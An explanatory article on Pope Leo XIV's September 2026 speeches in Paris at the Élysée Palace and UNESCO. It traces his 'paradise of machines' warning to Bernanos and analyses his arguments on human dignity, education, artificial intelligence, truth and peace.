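# Pope Leo XIV's UNESCO speech on artificial intelligence and his warning of a "paradise of machines" (September 2026)

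## What happened in Paris on 25 September 2026?

On Friday 25 September 2026, Pope Leo XIV gave two speeches in Paris that dealt with artificial intelligence. He gave the first around midday at the Élysée Palace, the French president's official residence, before President Emmanuel Macron, French authorities and foreign diplomats. The phrase "paradise of machines" comes from this speech. He gave the second a few hours later at the headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. There he contrasted machines that people call intelligent with human beings whom they discard as unproductive, and asked that new technologies serve people rather than dominate them. Accounts of the day often treat the two speeches as one.

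### The Pope, the Holy See and UNESCO

Leo XIV, born Robert Prevost in Chicago, became pope in May 2025. He is the first pope from the United States and was 71 when he landed in France, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pope arrives in France on first official visit in 18 years*. He has French ancestors on his father's side. He has counted AI among the greatest challenges facing humanity since the start of his pontificate, according to Associated Press' *Pope Leo warns humanity risks losing itself in a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026). His first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, also addresses AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope to the Church and often to the wider public. He signed it on 15 May 2026.

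The pope also heads the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. News reports usually call it "the Vatican", but it is the Holy See, rather than the territory of Vatican City, that exchanges ambassadors with states and sends missions to international organisations. It has been a permanent observer at UNESCO since 1952, which means it can follow the organisation's work and contribute to discussions but cannot vote.

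Leo XIV (2026) said in *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, the official Italian text of the UNESCO speech, that the Holy See is present at UNESCO because it is convinced that the future depends first of all on respect for the dignity of every human being. Its observer mission assesses and accompanies UNESCO's initiatives from that point of view. He called the organisation a privileged partner in the service of the common good and said the mission will mark its 75th anniversary in 2027.

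UNESCO dates from 1945 and has 194 member states and 12 associate members. Near the start of his speech, Leo quoted the first article of its constitution, which commits it to contributing to peace and security by using education, science and culture to strengthen collaboration between nations. The aim of that collaboration is universal respect for justice, the rule of law, human rights and fundamental freedoms. UNESCO's founding purpose of peace helps to explain why an event about AI also featured an olive tree and a "Book of Peace".

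The only other pope to speak at UNESCO in the past half century was John Paul II. He spoke on 2 June 1980, at the end of his first trip to France, about what culture and education mean for human dignity. Leo cited that address in his own.

### How the visit came about

The visit was planned by early summer. On 5 June Leo received UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, who then met Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's secretary of state. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Director General of UNESCO* (2026) records that the talks at the Secretariat of State covered education and the opportunities and challenges of AI. It also describes the September visit as part of the Pope's journey to France.

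At a press conference on 7 September, UNESCO representatives presented the event as an official visit to an international organisation, separate from the visit to France, according to The Tablet's *Pope’s visit will be ‘crucial moment’ for AI policy, says Unesco* (2026). It would be Leo's first visit to a UN agency outside Italy. The Vatican titled the trip an apostolic journey (the Church's term for a pope's travels as pastor) to France "and visit to the headquarters" of UNESCO. The distinction has some practical importance, because at the Élysée Leo was the guest of one government, while at UNESCO he was the guest of an organisation to which nearly every government belongs.

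Matthieu Guével, UNESCO's director of communications, told the same press conference that the visit would be a strong message of support for the United Nations and for multilateralism, the practice of states settling common problems together. He spoke before Donald Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations, so UNESCO did not choose this theme in response to Trump's statement.

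### France in September 2026

Leo was making the first state visit to France by a pope in 18 years. According to the Associated Press, Pope Francis travelled to Strasbourg, Marseille and Corsica but repeatedly refused to make a full state visit in his twelve years as pope.

France's constitution includes the principle of *laïcité*, the strict separation of religion and state. Peterson (2026), in *In a secular France, Pope Leo makes the case for faith*, describes a republic that formed part of its modern identity by separating from the Catholic Church. The French bishops strongly opposed two recent decisions. France wrote the right to abortion into its constitution in 2024, and shortly before the visit its lawmakers gave final approval to a bill that allows adults with incurable illnesses to receive lethal medication.

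Leo argued in his Élysée speech that an authentic secularity keeps the state and religious institutions in dialogue and working together for the common good, and does not exclude religion from public life or education. Peterson found Macron's interpretation of secularity similar.

Macron could not seek a third term and had about seven months left in office. His approval ratings were near record lows, with voters angry about the cost of living, public debt and the state of public services. Charles Mercier, a historian of Catholicism at the École pratique des hautes études in Paris, told the Associated Press that a president in that position may want to stand beside the pope and benefit from his popularity, which Mercier said was nothing new. Before the trip, organisers and reporters expected more than a million people to turn out over the four days.

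### The morning: Orly and the Élysée Palace

The Holy See's official programme, *Apostolic Journey of the Holy Father to France* (2026), lists these planned times for Friday 25 September:

| Time | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 07:50 | Departure from Rome | Fiumicino airport |
| 10:00 | Arrival and welcome ceremony | Orly airport |
| 11:00 | Courtesy visit to the president | Élysée Palace |
| 11:45 | Meeting with authorities, civil society and diplomats (the Élysée speech) | Élysée Palace |
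| 15:00 | Visit to UNESCO (the UNESCO speech) | UNESCO headquarters |
| 17:15 | Vespers | Notre-Dame Cathedral |
| 21:00 | Prayer vigil with young people | Stade de France, Saint-Denis |

Church bells rang across France as the Pope's plane landed. Macron and his wife Brigitte met him on a red carpet on the tarmac, and Macron later received him at the Élysée for a courtesy visit before the speeches.

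Macron smiled broadly as Leo spoke in French, and said that the visit brought "a source of hope" to many French people. He said France was on the side of peace, effective multilateralism and the United Nations Charter. Leo's warning about a "paradise of machines" was part of a broader speech to a government. He also spoke of the wars in Europe and the Middle East, called the doctrine of nuclear deterrence mistaken, and described the right to life as the foundation of every other human right.

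### The afternoon: UNESCO

Leo had lunch at the apostolic nunciature, the Holy See's embassy in Paris, and then went to UNESCO, where the organisation's own programme was already under way. According to *Unesco vor Papstbesuch*, an 8 August report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, a morning forum called "Youth in the Digital Age" was to bring young people together with artists, researchers and public figures. They would discuss the themes of *Magnifica humanitas* and formulate new norms for the digital age. At the formal ceremony in the afternoon, the Pope and the director-general would each give a keynote speech.

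UNESCO devoted the day to artificial intelligence, the integrity of information, education and artistic creation, all of which are part of its mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, calls the Pope's address the day's centrepiece. Given these subjects, Leo's audience had come to hear about schools, media and art as much as about computing.

El-Enany and Monsignor Roberto Campisi, the Holy See's permanent observer, received the Pope at the door. Arocho Esteves (2026) reports in *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’* that Leo signed the guestbook with a wish that UNESCO would continue to promote international cooperation in education, science and culture. He greeted several UNESCO representatives, then met briefly in private with El-Enany.

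From there his hosts took him to the Square of Tolerance, a garden at the headquarters that honours Yitzhak Rabin, the former Israeli prime minister. The Israeli sculptor Dani Karavan designed it, with an old olive tree at the centre, to symbolise the Israeli-Palestinian peace process. UNESCO had announced that Leo would make a symbolic gesture for peace there.

AgenSIR's *Papa in Francia* (2026) lists the stages that followed. The Italian agency published it at 15:07, a few minutes after the scheduled start, so the later part gives the organisers' planned order. Leo was to walk with El-Enany through a hall hung with art from UNESCO's regional groups to Room I for the ceremony. El-Enany would welcome him, the hosts would present him with the Book of Peace, and Leo would then speak. He was to greet some of the staff on his way out and leave at 16:30.

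In his welcome, El-Enany called the visit a high tribute to UNESCO's 80 years of service to peace and a confirmation of its long ties with the Vatican, according to Vetogate's *خالد العناني* (2026), an Egyptian news report.

Diplomats, academics and youth delegates made up much of the audience. Leo greeted representatives of member states, observers, international organisations, universities and civil society. UNESCO had said at a press conference on 7 September that it expected delegates from all 194 members. Those members include governments that disagree sharply about how, or whether, to regulate AI together.

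As part of the August plan, UNESCO had announced that it and the Holy See would sign a framework agreement to strengthen their cooperation on AI. AgenSIR lists the presentation of the book, the speeches and the greetings, but no signing. The announcement is evidence that both sides intended a lasting arrangement, but it remains uncertain whether they concluded one that afternoon.

### The evening and the days after

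Leo's next stop was Notre-Dame, where he celebrated vespers, the Church's evening prayer, with bishops, priests, deacons, members of religious orders and seminarians. He was scheduled to cross the city in an open car. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo* describes his address at Notre-Dame and the one at UNESCO as the two strong speeches of the day, but other coverage of 25 September may mean a different pair when it mentions "two speeches".

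The day ended at the Stade de France in Saint-Denis, north of Paris, where about 80,000 people aged 17 to 35 filled the stadium for an evening of gospel, pop worship and theatre. The Brussels Times' *Thousands of French youths give Leo XIV a rousing welcome* (2026) describes his entry in the popemobile shortly after nine, to chants of his name, and theatrical scenes about French saints. *Pope encourages French youth to seek holiness during visually rich stadium vigil* (de Sury, 2026) reports that Leo urged the crowd to pursue holiness and peace. The size and mood of the gathering are some evidence against the view that the Church is in retreat in France, though they reflect the enthusiasm of committed young Catholics more than belief in the country at large.

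The programme for the remaining three days was mostly pastoral. On Saturday Leo was due to visit a centre for social support and integration in Paris, meet newly baptised Catholics and attend an open-air Mass on the Place de la Concorde before flying to Lourdes, the pilgrimage town in the south-west. He was to spend Sunday there with the French bishops, the sick and the pilgrims. On Monday he was to visit Metz, in the north-east, where Robert Schuman, one of the founders of European integration, had worked. He was due to attend an interfaith meeting there, another meeting on peace and unity in Europe, and Mass in the cathedral before flying back to Rome.

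## Where did the Pope say "paradise of machines", and what did he mean?

Leo XIV used the phrase in his midday speech at the Élysée Palace. He appears to have taken it from the French Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos. He warned that people can lose their humanity as machines come to shape daily life, and as a remedy he proposed teaching people to judge what is good. He did not predict that machines would seize power or ask anyone to stop building them.

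The timing of the first reports shows that Leo used the phrase before he arrived at UNESCO. The Associated Press quoted the sentence in a report that describes the UNESCO visit as still to come. French outlets published the phrase even earlier. Boursorama's *A l'Elysée, le pape Léon XIV offensif sur la laïcité* (2026) appeared at 13:39 Paris time and RTL's *Un paradis de machines* (2026) at 14:25, and Leo was scheduled to arrive at UNESCO at 15:00.

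### The argument that leads to the phrase

*Apostolic Journey to France* (Leo XIV, 2026), the official English text of the Élysée speech, opens with the Pope's family origins in Normandy and Béarn. He then praises French scholarship and the rebuilding of Notre-Dame after the fire. He admires the restoration both as a technical feat and as a sign that people working together can bring back something they had thought lost for good.

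He then turns to France's Christian roots, saying that Christianity helped humanism flourish in sixteenth-century France and that later thinkers, up to the Enlightenment, brought about advances including the recognition of human rights. He grounds those rights in the nature of the human person and singles out religious freedom. He describes liberty, equality and fraternity, the national motto, as universal ethical demands that also find inspiration in the Gospel. He also mentions the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations proclaimed in Paris and the French jurist René Cassin helped draft. He quotes John Paul II's view that any threat to human rights endangers peace, whether it affects people's material or spiritual lives.

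Leo argues that respect for human dignity is a question for every age and has to keep pace with social change and technical progress. In Catholic teaching, dignity is the worth every person has by existing, so it stays the same while the threats to it change. Before giving any warning, he acknowledges that technology has greatly improved living conditions over the centuries.

The Pope said that people urgently need education in ethical discernment, and need to be able to acknowledge the moral good, if they are to keep their humanity amid a "paradise of machines" that is "invading and conditioning our daily lives". In Catholic usage, discernment is the practice of judging which course is the good one in a particular situation, a skill that a list of rules for using software would not supply.

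Someone who rejects Leo's history, and thinks the French won their rights against the Church rather than with its help, may well still agree with him that new machines raise new questions about dignity. His last step is harder to accept, because speaking of acknowledging the moral good assumes that there is a good for people to recognise, and not only a set of preferences to balance. Leo also doesn't say here who should do the teaching, which is a political question in France because he argued in the same speech that secularity should not shut religion out of education.

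### The debt to Georges Bernanos

The Associated Press puts "paradise of machines" in quotation marks within the Pope's sentence, which suggests that he was borrowing the phrase. Zazoom's *Bernanos citato dal Papa all' Eliseo* (2026), an item from the same day on an Italian news aggregator, attributes the phrase to Bernanos, who wrote *The Diary of a Country Priest*. According to the item, Leo credited Bernanos with sensing the danger of a future in which blind obedience and irresponsibility could dominate a "Paradise of Machines".

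An aggregator is weak evidence by itself, but Bernanos's writing supports the attribution. In *La France contre les robots*, an essay from his wartime exile in Brazil, he called obedience and irresponsibility the two magic words that would open the paradise of a machine civilisation. The aggregator's account of the speech also mentions obedience, irresponsibility and a paradise of machines together, so this essay is probably the source.

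The phrase comes from Bernanos, who worried about people who do as they are told and feel answerable for nothing. He thought machines would make that condition comfortable, which would explain the word "paradise", a place people enter willingly. His worry also fits the remedy of education in judgement. If the trouble is that people have stopped judging for themselves, teaching them to judge addresses it more directly than banning the machines.

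### What the warning amounts to

Leo treats the spread of machines through daily life as already happening, and the loss of humanity as avoidable. "Conditioning" suggests a gradual influence on what people do and expect. To take an example that is not Leo's, a man might ask a chatbot whether to forgive his brother and then do what it advises. Even if the advice is good, he has handed over a decision that was his to make, and if he does this often he may get worse at making such decisions.

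Leo's warning would apply even to ordinary software with no aims of its own, if enough people relied on it in the wrong way. His concern is different from the fear, common in AI safety research, that very capable systems will escape human control. A reader could reject that fear and still share Leo's concern, or think his concern minor by comparison.

The warning is hard to test, because Leo did not say how to measure a loss of humanity or how anyone would notice it. A sceptic can also point out that Bernanos wrote before computers were on sale. If the phrase suited the machines of the 1940s, it may express a long-standing unease about technology more than a finding about AI. The best reply is that chatbots offer advice on questions that call for discernment, whereas tractors and telephone exchanges took over physical or routine work. On that view, the phrase fits the present better than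 it fitted Bernanos's own time. Whether people's judgement weakens when they rely on such advice is an empirical question that the warning does not settle.

### Life, death and nuclear weapons

Leo discussed several subjects at the Élysée, including AI. According to the Associated Press, he told his hosts that no other human right can stand without the right to life. They would almost certainly have connected this to France's recent decisions on abortion and assisted dying. Boursorama quotes a sharper line, in which he criticised "the offer of a programmed death". La Veduta's *Papa Leone XIV a Parigi* (2026), an Italian digest of the foreign press, cites *Le Monde* as reporting that he also condemned surrogacy, the buying of organs and the idea of "organising" one's own death.

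Like the warning about machines, these passages assume that a person's worth does not depend on health, usefulness or ability. That premise does not settle every case Leo applies it to. A supporter of assisted dying could accept it and agree with everything he said about machines, but still reject what he said about the end of life. They may hold that choosing the time of one's death is part of respecting the equal worth of each life.

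Leo called the doctrine of nuclear deterrence "mistaken" because it was feeding a new arms race. France, which has its own nuclear weapons, relies on this doctrine of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Leo said people have to build peace daily through dialogue and justice, and that it is not a balance of power. He also praised France, and Atlasinfo's *Léon XIV à l'Élysée* (2026) leads with his statement that the country has a vocation to remain a tireless maker of peace and of multilateralism, especially within Europe.

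### Macron's response

Macron apparently spoke before Leo and was welcoming him, not answering the passage on machines, since Leo's opening lines thank the president for his "words of welcome". Macron told the Pope that it was moving to have him in France for an extended visit, according to the Associated Press. He also explained France's support for the UN Charter and for international law by saying that no life is worth less than another and that every people deserves protection. This is close to Leo's premise about dignity, but Macron applied it to relations between states.

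The two governments had reasons to stress agreement. Élysée's *Voyage apostolique du Pape Léon XIV en France* (2026), the presidency's page on the visit, describes a dialogue based on shared values and commitments and says that Macron and the Pope first met at the Vatican in April. AI was also on Macron's agenda, and three days before the Pope arrived, the presidency published an announcement about a coalition to protect children and their rights in the age of AI.

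Euronews' *À l'Élysée, Emmanuel Macron et Léon XIV confrontent deux visions* (2026) instead presents the meeting as a confrontation between two visions of France and the world. Both descriptions are partly true. Leo and Macron agreed about multilateralism, but Leo also criticised French law on assisted dying and French defence policy on deterrence to Macron in person.

Leo ended by quoting his host, Macron, who had told the French bishops in 2018 that a Church with no interest in worldly questions would fall short of its vocation, and that a president with no interest in the Church and Catholics would fail in his duty. AgoraVox's *Léon XIV à l'Élysée* (2026), an article on a French citizen-journalism site, reproduces the passage. The quotation suited a speech about worldly questions, because it let Leo use the president's own words to defend his right to raise them.

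### How the press carried the phrase

The phrase "paradise of machines" spread quickly, largely through the Associated Press. PBS News' *Pope opens France trip with warning* (2026) in the United States and AsiaOne's *Pope warns a 'paradise of machines' could undermine humanity* (2026) in Singapore both open with the agency's sentence that such a paradise "risked undermining humanity". The paraphrase is fair, but it presents the machines as the threat and omits the call for education.

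Other outlets went further. CNA's *Pope Leo warns that AI is creating 'paradise of machines'* (2026) turned Leo's conditional sentence about machines in general into a statement about what AI is doing now. According to Fortune, which republished the Associated Press report, Leo's view was that AI should remain a tool and not displace "or ultimately destroy humanity". But his sentence at the Élysée was about people losing their humanity while they go on living, not about extinction.

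The emphasis on AI was an editorial choice. Vietti's (2026) summary of the speech in the Italian magazine *Tempi*, headlined *Libertà religiosa, vita, pace e radici cristiane* ("Religious freedom, life, peace and Christian roots"), mentions secularity, the end of life, surrogacy and war, but not AI. Readers in different countries could have come away with quite different impressions of what Leo said.

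Some readers saw the two speeches reported as if they were one. The first version of the agency's report said that Leo had raised his concerns about science, life and human rights in his speech at the Élysée. Deccan Chronicle's *Pope Warns A Paradise of Machines Could Undermine Humanity* (2026) carries a later version, which says he raised them at the Élysée "and then" at UNESCO. The addition is accurate, but it makes it harder to tell what he said where. Euronews avoided the problem by covering the afternoon on a separate live page, *IA : le pape Léon XIV alerte sur les risques de "déshumanisation"* (2026).

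*Pope* (Rothschild, 2026), published on Axios that evening, misplaces one of Leo's remarks. It quotes him as saying at the Élysée that people attribute "intelligence" to computational systems while struggling to recognise the dignity of human persons. The Catholic agency OSV News and the technology site The Next Web both place that sentence at UNESCO, where it belongs as part of the afternoon's contrast between machines that people call intelligent and human beings whom they discard. The article then gives the "paradise of machines" sentence, which Leo did speak at the Élysée, so the two quotations appear to be consecutive remarks from one address. It also dates the speech to Thursday, but Leo gave it on Friday. The article links to the Associated Press for its account of the speech, and a combined version of that report may have brought the two sentences together.

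## What did the Pope argue at UNESCO?

Leo XIV told UNESCO that its work in education, science and culture depends on the older question of what it means to be human. He answered that every person is born of someone else, needs care, grows, suffers and dies, and has a dignity that neither illness nor lack of ability takes away. He judged artificial intelligence by that answer, along with war, propaganda and the domination of weaker peoples by stronger ones.

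AI takes up a fairly small part of the speech. Nasz Dziennik's *Pokój wymaga prawdy* (2026), a Polish newspaper summary that follows the address to its end, gives two of its twelve paragraphs to technology. The others cover human dignity, the unity of peoples, care for the weak, religion and the state of international institutions. A summary only roughly reflects the proportions of the original, so the real share could be anywhere from a tenth to a quarter. In *León XIV defiende en la UNESCO la vida desde el vientre materno* (2026), the Spanish Catholic site InfoVaticana puts it higher, at "a good part" of the speech, although the article's headline is about the defence of life from the womb until death.

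### UNESCO's purpose and John Paul II's speech of 1980

Leo began by quoting UNESCO's founding aim of serving peace, and said that international cooperation rests on building a just world together. He greeted the delegates, describing himself as a witness to peace, and said that as a pastor he was bringing them the word of the Church. He cited Paul VI's 1964 encyclical *Ecclesiam suam*, on the Church's dialogue with the world. This opening made his religious position clear to an audience representing governments of every religion and of none.

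Leo XIV took his standard for human development from another encyclical by Paul VI, *Populorum progressio* (1967), which holds that development is authentic only if it promotes every person and the whole person, including mind and spirit as well as income. Leo took his definition of the common good as the "social form of dignity" from his own *Magnifica humanitas*. By that definition, a policy that makes a country richer while treating some of its people as expendable does not serve the common good.

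Leo then turned to John Paul II, who had quoted a Latin sentence in his own UNESCO address, *genus humanum arte et ratione vivit*, "the human race lives by art and reason". It comes from a commentary on Aristotle by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who explained that instinct moves other animals to act, while human beings direct their actions by judgement. John Paul II concluded that people live a truly human life through culture. He could point to his native Poland, which had kept its identity through its culture when neighbouring powers partitioned and occupied it.

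Leo defined culture as the way of being by which people give meaning to everything they do, so a funeral custom would count as much as an opera. He invited his hosts to think of UNESCO as a place where humanity reflects on itself, its history and its future. He added that nobody can promote education, science and culture without promoting the lives of the men and women who make them. This step, which doesn't require belief in God, took him from culture to the human person, his subject for most of the speech.

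### Education and the question of meaning

Leo spoke about education from the Catholic Church's centuries of experience running schools and universities. According to Schwibach's *Die Menschheitsfamilie zwischen Babel und Pfingsten* (2026), he recalled that Catholic communities had taught people to read and write even in the poorest and most remote places. He also mentioned the Global Compact on Education, an initiative of Pope Francis. But he said these works mattered less than the conviction behind them, which is that no education is complete unless it addresses the question of meaning.

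He explained this with a distinction he credited to John Paul II, who saw education as helping people to "be" more and not merely to "have" more. For example, a nursing course that teaches a student to read a heart monitor gives her a skill, which is something she has. If the course also makes her think about what she owes a dying patient, it may change the kind of person she is. *At UNESCO, Pope Laments Paradox of Celebrating Artificial Intellegence* (2026), a report in the Diocese of Brooklyn's newspaper, The Tablet, links the distinction to *Magnifica humanitas*.

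Many teachers with no religion would agree with Leo up to this point but may disagree with his next claim, that this kind of education includes recognising the person's transcendence. He means that human beings are open to something beyond the material world, which for him is God. French state schools, which are secular by law, teach ethics without making that claim. The head of such a school could agree that pupils should ask what their lives are for, but deny that their education is incomplete without a religious answer.

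### What it means to be human

According to Schwibach, Leo's central question was what a human being is, and he described it as the core of every form of knowledge, art and religion. He said that even in the twenty-first century nobody can assume humanity knows the answer, and that each generation has to ask again, especially given the tragedies that continue to happen.

His own answer begins with birth. In the official English wording, published in Catholic Culture's *The future depends on respecting the dignity of the human person*, the human person is before all else "someone who is conceived and born". Nobody chooses to be born, or chooses their parents or the time and place of their birth, so to be human is first of all to be somebody's child. Leo concluded that if all people are children, all are brothers and sisters.

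He then turned to what newborn children need. Gość Niedzielny's *Leon XIV w UNESCO* (2026), a Polish account based on Vatican News, quotes him as saying that people are poor from birth and need bread and words, care and love. The reference to words links this passage to the one on culture, because children get language, like food, from other people. Leo argued that people who forget how they began lose sight of what life is. They cut life off from a history that everyone shares and come to see it as a commodity, no longer as a gift. Others can then betray, discard, exploit or deceive the weakest.

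This is psychologically plausible. A man who believes he made himself may see people who depend on others only as a burden. If he remembers that somebody once fed him and taught him to speak, he has a reason to see them differently, though he still may not.

Leo said that remembering our common humanity means recognising its grandeur, or immense potential, as well as its weakness. Evil and injustice diminish this grandeur. According to allAfrica's *UNESCO* (2026), an article from the Congolese newspaper *Les Dépêches de Brazzaville*, he spoke of a responsibility towards history. People grow, learn and work with their hands and minds, and he said they should use that work to cultivate the earth and create works of art, not to disfigure or destroy them. Freedom is also part of this grandeur. He called it beautiful when people direct it to what is good and true, and named that beauty justice.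 He said freedom becomes ugly when it turns into arbitrariness, violence or a thirst for power.

The last part of the answer is that a human being is someone who dies as well as someone who is born. The Catholic Herald quotes Leo as saying that our dignity is not "dependent upon our abilities". Illness and suffering don't destroy that dignity, which he said calls for loving care at every stage of life.

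### Where the answer depends on belief in God

Near the start of the speech, Leo based this dignity on the claim that God created every human being in his own image. Several later steps in his argument rely on this religious premise to different degrees.

The step from "all are children" to "all are brothers and sisters" relies heavily on belief in God. Everyone has parents, but people are siblings only if they share a parent. For a Christian, that shared parent is God. Someone without that belief can appeal instead to common ancestry, or to the fact that every person starts life helpless. Either gives a reason for fellow feeling, but a weaker one, because few people think they owe a very distant cousin what they owe a sister.

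The word "gift" also has both a religious and a secular reading. A gift normally has a giver, and for Leo that is God. The secular reading is that nobody earned the start they had in life. This still supports some of his claims, such as that people who did well owe something to those who did not.

His claim that dignity doesn't depend on ability has wide support outside the churches. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 says that all human beings are born equal in dignity, and its drafters left out any mention of God so that states with different beliefs could accept it. Most of Leo's audience at UNESCO had already accepted the conclusion, but they had not agreed on a reason for it, which matters when someone challenges it. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, for instance, denies that membership of the human species gives a being special worth, and holds that capacities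 such as feeling pain count instead.

Leo's own tradition also presents a difficulty. Aquinas thought that reason distinguishes human beings from other animals, and reason looks like an ability. If dignity came from using reason, a newborn baby or a woman with advanced dementia would have less dignity. Catholic thinkers usually reply that people have dignity because of the kind of being they are, even if they cannot use all the powers of that kind. Leo can therefore praise human reason while denying that a person's worth depends on how well they can reason.

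The word "conceived" is more divisive than the rest because it places the beginning of a person's dignity before birth. Many people who believe everyone already born has equal dignity disagree. Leo's argument about machines doesn't depend on this claim, because the people he describes as discarded for low productivity include many adults whose dignity no one in the room would have disputed in principle.

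### War, science and peace

Leo called war the most terrible of human works, because in war people make science itself serve an inhuman will to destroy and kill. He quoted the preamble of UNESCO's constitution, which he thought had lost none of its force. It says that wars begin in the minds of men, and that people must therefore build the defences of peace there too.

UNESCO's founders adopted its constitution in November 1945, three months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Leo said humanity had learned by then that scientific progress without wisdom can become a weapon, that culture that serves an ideology can turn into falsehood and propaganda, and that education that abandons truth can become a means of manipulating consciences. These warnings lead into his later remarks on AI because they treat knowledge and technical power as good things that people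 can turn against one another.

The Pope said that peace cannot come from "treaties alone" or from compromises between opposing forces. In Catholic Culture's wording, real peace comes from justice as a virtue, not from "a mere contract". It also depends on an upright will that can recognise another person as a brother or sister, rather than on an unstable balance of interests. He had similarly denied that peace is a balance of power at the Élysée a few hours earlier.

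The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant famously argued that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent enough to see that it was in their interest. His argument is a reason to doubt that peace needs virtue, and rivals who distrust each other do sometimes keep treaties for decades. Leo can answer that an agreement based only on interests may fail when those interests change. The two views are compatible in practice, because the word "alone" leaves room for treaties. Leo was saying that treaties need a culture of peace around them, which UNESCO exists to build.

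### Machines that people call intelligent

Leo raised the subject of technology while discussing science and education, two of UNESCO's fields. Stanciuc reports that he first observed that machines have taken over many human tasks over the years. He saw something new in people calling some of these machines intelligent, a word for the human faculty of thought. He asked that new technologies remain at the service of the human person and not become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice". The phrase "yet another" implies that people have already used many earlier inventions to control one another.

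He then called it a paradox that people attribute intelligence to computer systems yet struggle to recognise the dignity of human beings. He said they judge human lives "according to the criterion of efficiency" and reject and discard people they no longer consider productive. He also worried that ideas and relationships might become poorer through "a process of dehumanization", as Arocho Esteves quotes him.

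The two halves of the paradox are logically compatible, since an engineer can call a program intelligent and still treat her elderly father with complete respect. The connection between them is clearer if one assumes, as Leo does not, that a being's worth depends on how well it performs. Anyone who believes this and also measures intelligence by performance will have trouble saying why a person matters more than a machine that scores higher. In Leo's account of dignity, worth never depends on performance, so a machine that writes better reports than a clerk does not reduce the clerk's worth, though it may affect the clerk's job.

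His conclusion about dignity therefore holds even if AI systems really are intelligent, though he seems to have disliked the use of that word. Advances in AI can't undermine it either. To reject it, a listener would have to argue that some people matter less because they can do less, and very few delegates at UNESCO would say so in public.

Leo's claim that societies do judge people by their output is a separate, empirical one, which he offered as an observation, without figures. He did not say that AI causes this, and people were judging one another by output long before computers. The subheading of Stanciuc's article sums up the worry well, saying that machines may become more like us, but we may also start treating people like machines.

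### Information, meaning and truth

Leo then turned from machines and work to communication. He said that people now exchange information faster but not more truthfully, and that having more of it doesn't make them wiser. allAfrica adds that he thinks the new channels can hinder dialogue instead of helping it. He said that artificial intelligence "amplifies this problem". The Tablet reports this as a warning that AI can amplify misinformation, but his complaint also covered accurate information, which can arrive in such quantities that nobody stops to think about it.

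He argued that AI systems can correlate data, or find which things tend to occur together, but cannot answer questions about the meaning of human life, because that meaning is "rooted in lived experience". The argument also assumes that these systems have no lived experience, which Leo apparently thought too obvious to defend. The conclusion also depends on what counts as an answer. A chatbot can tell a widow what Aristotle, the Buddha and the Book of Job say about grief. Leo presumably meant that the chatbot has never lost anyone, and that she is asking for something only a person who can suffer loss can give.

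"Meaning is the oxygen of the mind," he said. He seems to have meant that knowing facts is not enough without a sense of meaning. In his view, education is incomplete without the question of meaning. If AI can't answer that question, a school that left all its teaching to AI would leave out the part he considered essential.

Leo called the search for truth a matter of justice. In the classical definition, which Catholic teaching shares, justice means giving each person what they are due. If people have a right to take part in decisions about their common life, others owe them the truth about it, and someone who floods them with falsehoods wrongs them even if no one loses money. The idea fits Leo's earlier remark about education that abandons truth and manipulates consciences, and it requires no religious belief.

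He praised a UNESCO media literacy programme as a practical step. It teaches people to use media and digital tools with care. At the Élysée he had also proposed education as the remedy, but he meant education in moral judgement. The UNESCO programme teaches narrower skills, such as checking where a video came from before sharing it. Someone could be very good at this and still make poor moral choices, so on Leo's view people would need both.

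He asked the international community to give particular attention to children and young people, whose vulnerability in the digital age "must never become an opportunity for exploitation". He said technologies should support their growth, education and relationships, and protect their freedom to think and discern for themselves. This is probably the most widely accepted of his points about technology. Governments disagree about which measures to use, such as age limits or rules on product design, and about how much harm the evidence shows.

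### Babel and Pentecost

Leo then used two Bible stories to contrast two ways of uniting people. Both stories are about languages, which made them fitting for UNESCO.

In the story of the Tower of Babel, from Genesis, the first book of the Bible, the whole world speaks one language. People settle on a plain, learn to make bricks, and start building a city with a tower that reaches the sky. They want to make a name for themselves and are afraid of being scattered over the earth. God sees that with one language they will be able to do anything they plan. He confuses their speech so that they can't understand each other, and they stop building. He then scatters them. The story explains the name Babel, Hebrew for Babylon, by its similarity to a Hebrew word for "confuse".

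The story of Pentecost is in the Acts of the Apostles, a New Testament book about the first Christians. Fifty days after Easter, the followers of Jesus are together in Jerusalem when they hear a sound like a violent wind and see what look like tongues of fire. The Holy Spirit enables them to speak other languages. A crowd gathers of Jews from many places, including Persia, Egypt and Rome, and each is astonished to hear his own language. Some bystanders joke that the speakers are drunk.

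Christians have long read Pentecost as the reversal of Babel. It matters to Leo that the visitors at Pentecost understand the message in their own languages, without returning to a single one. He therefore took Babel as an image of "a unity imposed through domination", in which power tries to make everyone alike and produces division. Pentecost is his image of a unity that keeps differences, so that nations and cultures can live together without losing their identity. The Catholic Herald quotes him as saying that the corruption of culture finds its redemption "in the public square of Pentecost".

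Leo's reading of Babel as a story of domination goes beyond the text of Genesis, where no ruler forces anyone to build. The people encourage one another out of ambition and fear, and God divides them. Like Leo, readers since antiquity have connected the tower with tyranny, partly because the preceding chapter names Babel as the beginning of the kingdom of Nimrod, a mighty warrior.

Leo said the temptation of Babel returns today in globalisation without fraternity, in rapacious forms of neocolonialism (control of poorer countries by economic or cultural means), in the imposition of ideologies, and in the reduction of human relations to commercial exchange. AI is not on the list as InfoVaticana and Nasz Dziennik report it, though some of his listeners may themselves have extended the image to a world in which most people get their answers from a few AI systems built in two countries.

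A delegate who does not believe that the Holy Spirit came down in Jerusalem can still use the two stories as models of cooperation. UNESCO works in several official languages and protects the heritage of nearly two hundred states, which is close to what Leo admired in Pentecost. But belief affects hope, because a Christian believes Pentecost happened and shows that such unity is possible, while others see it as a picture of something people would have to achieve by themselves.

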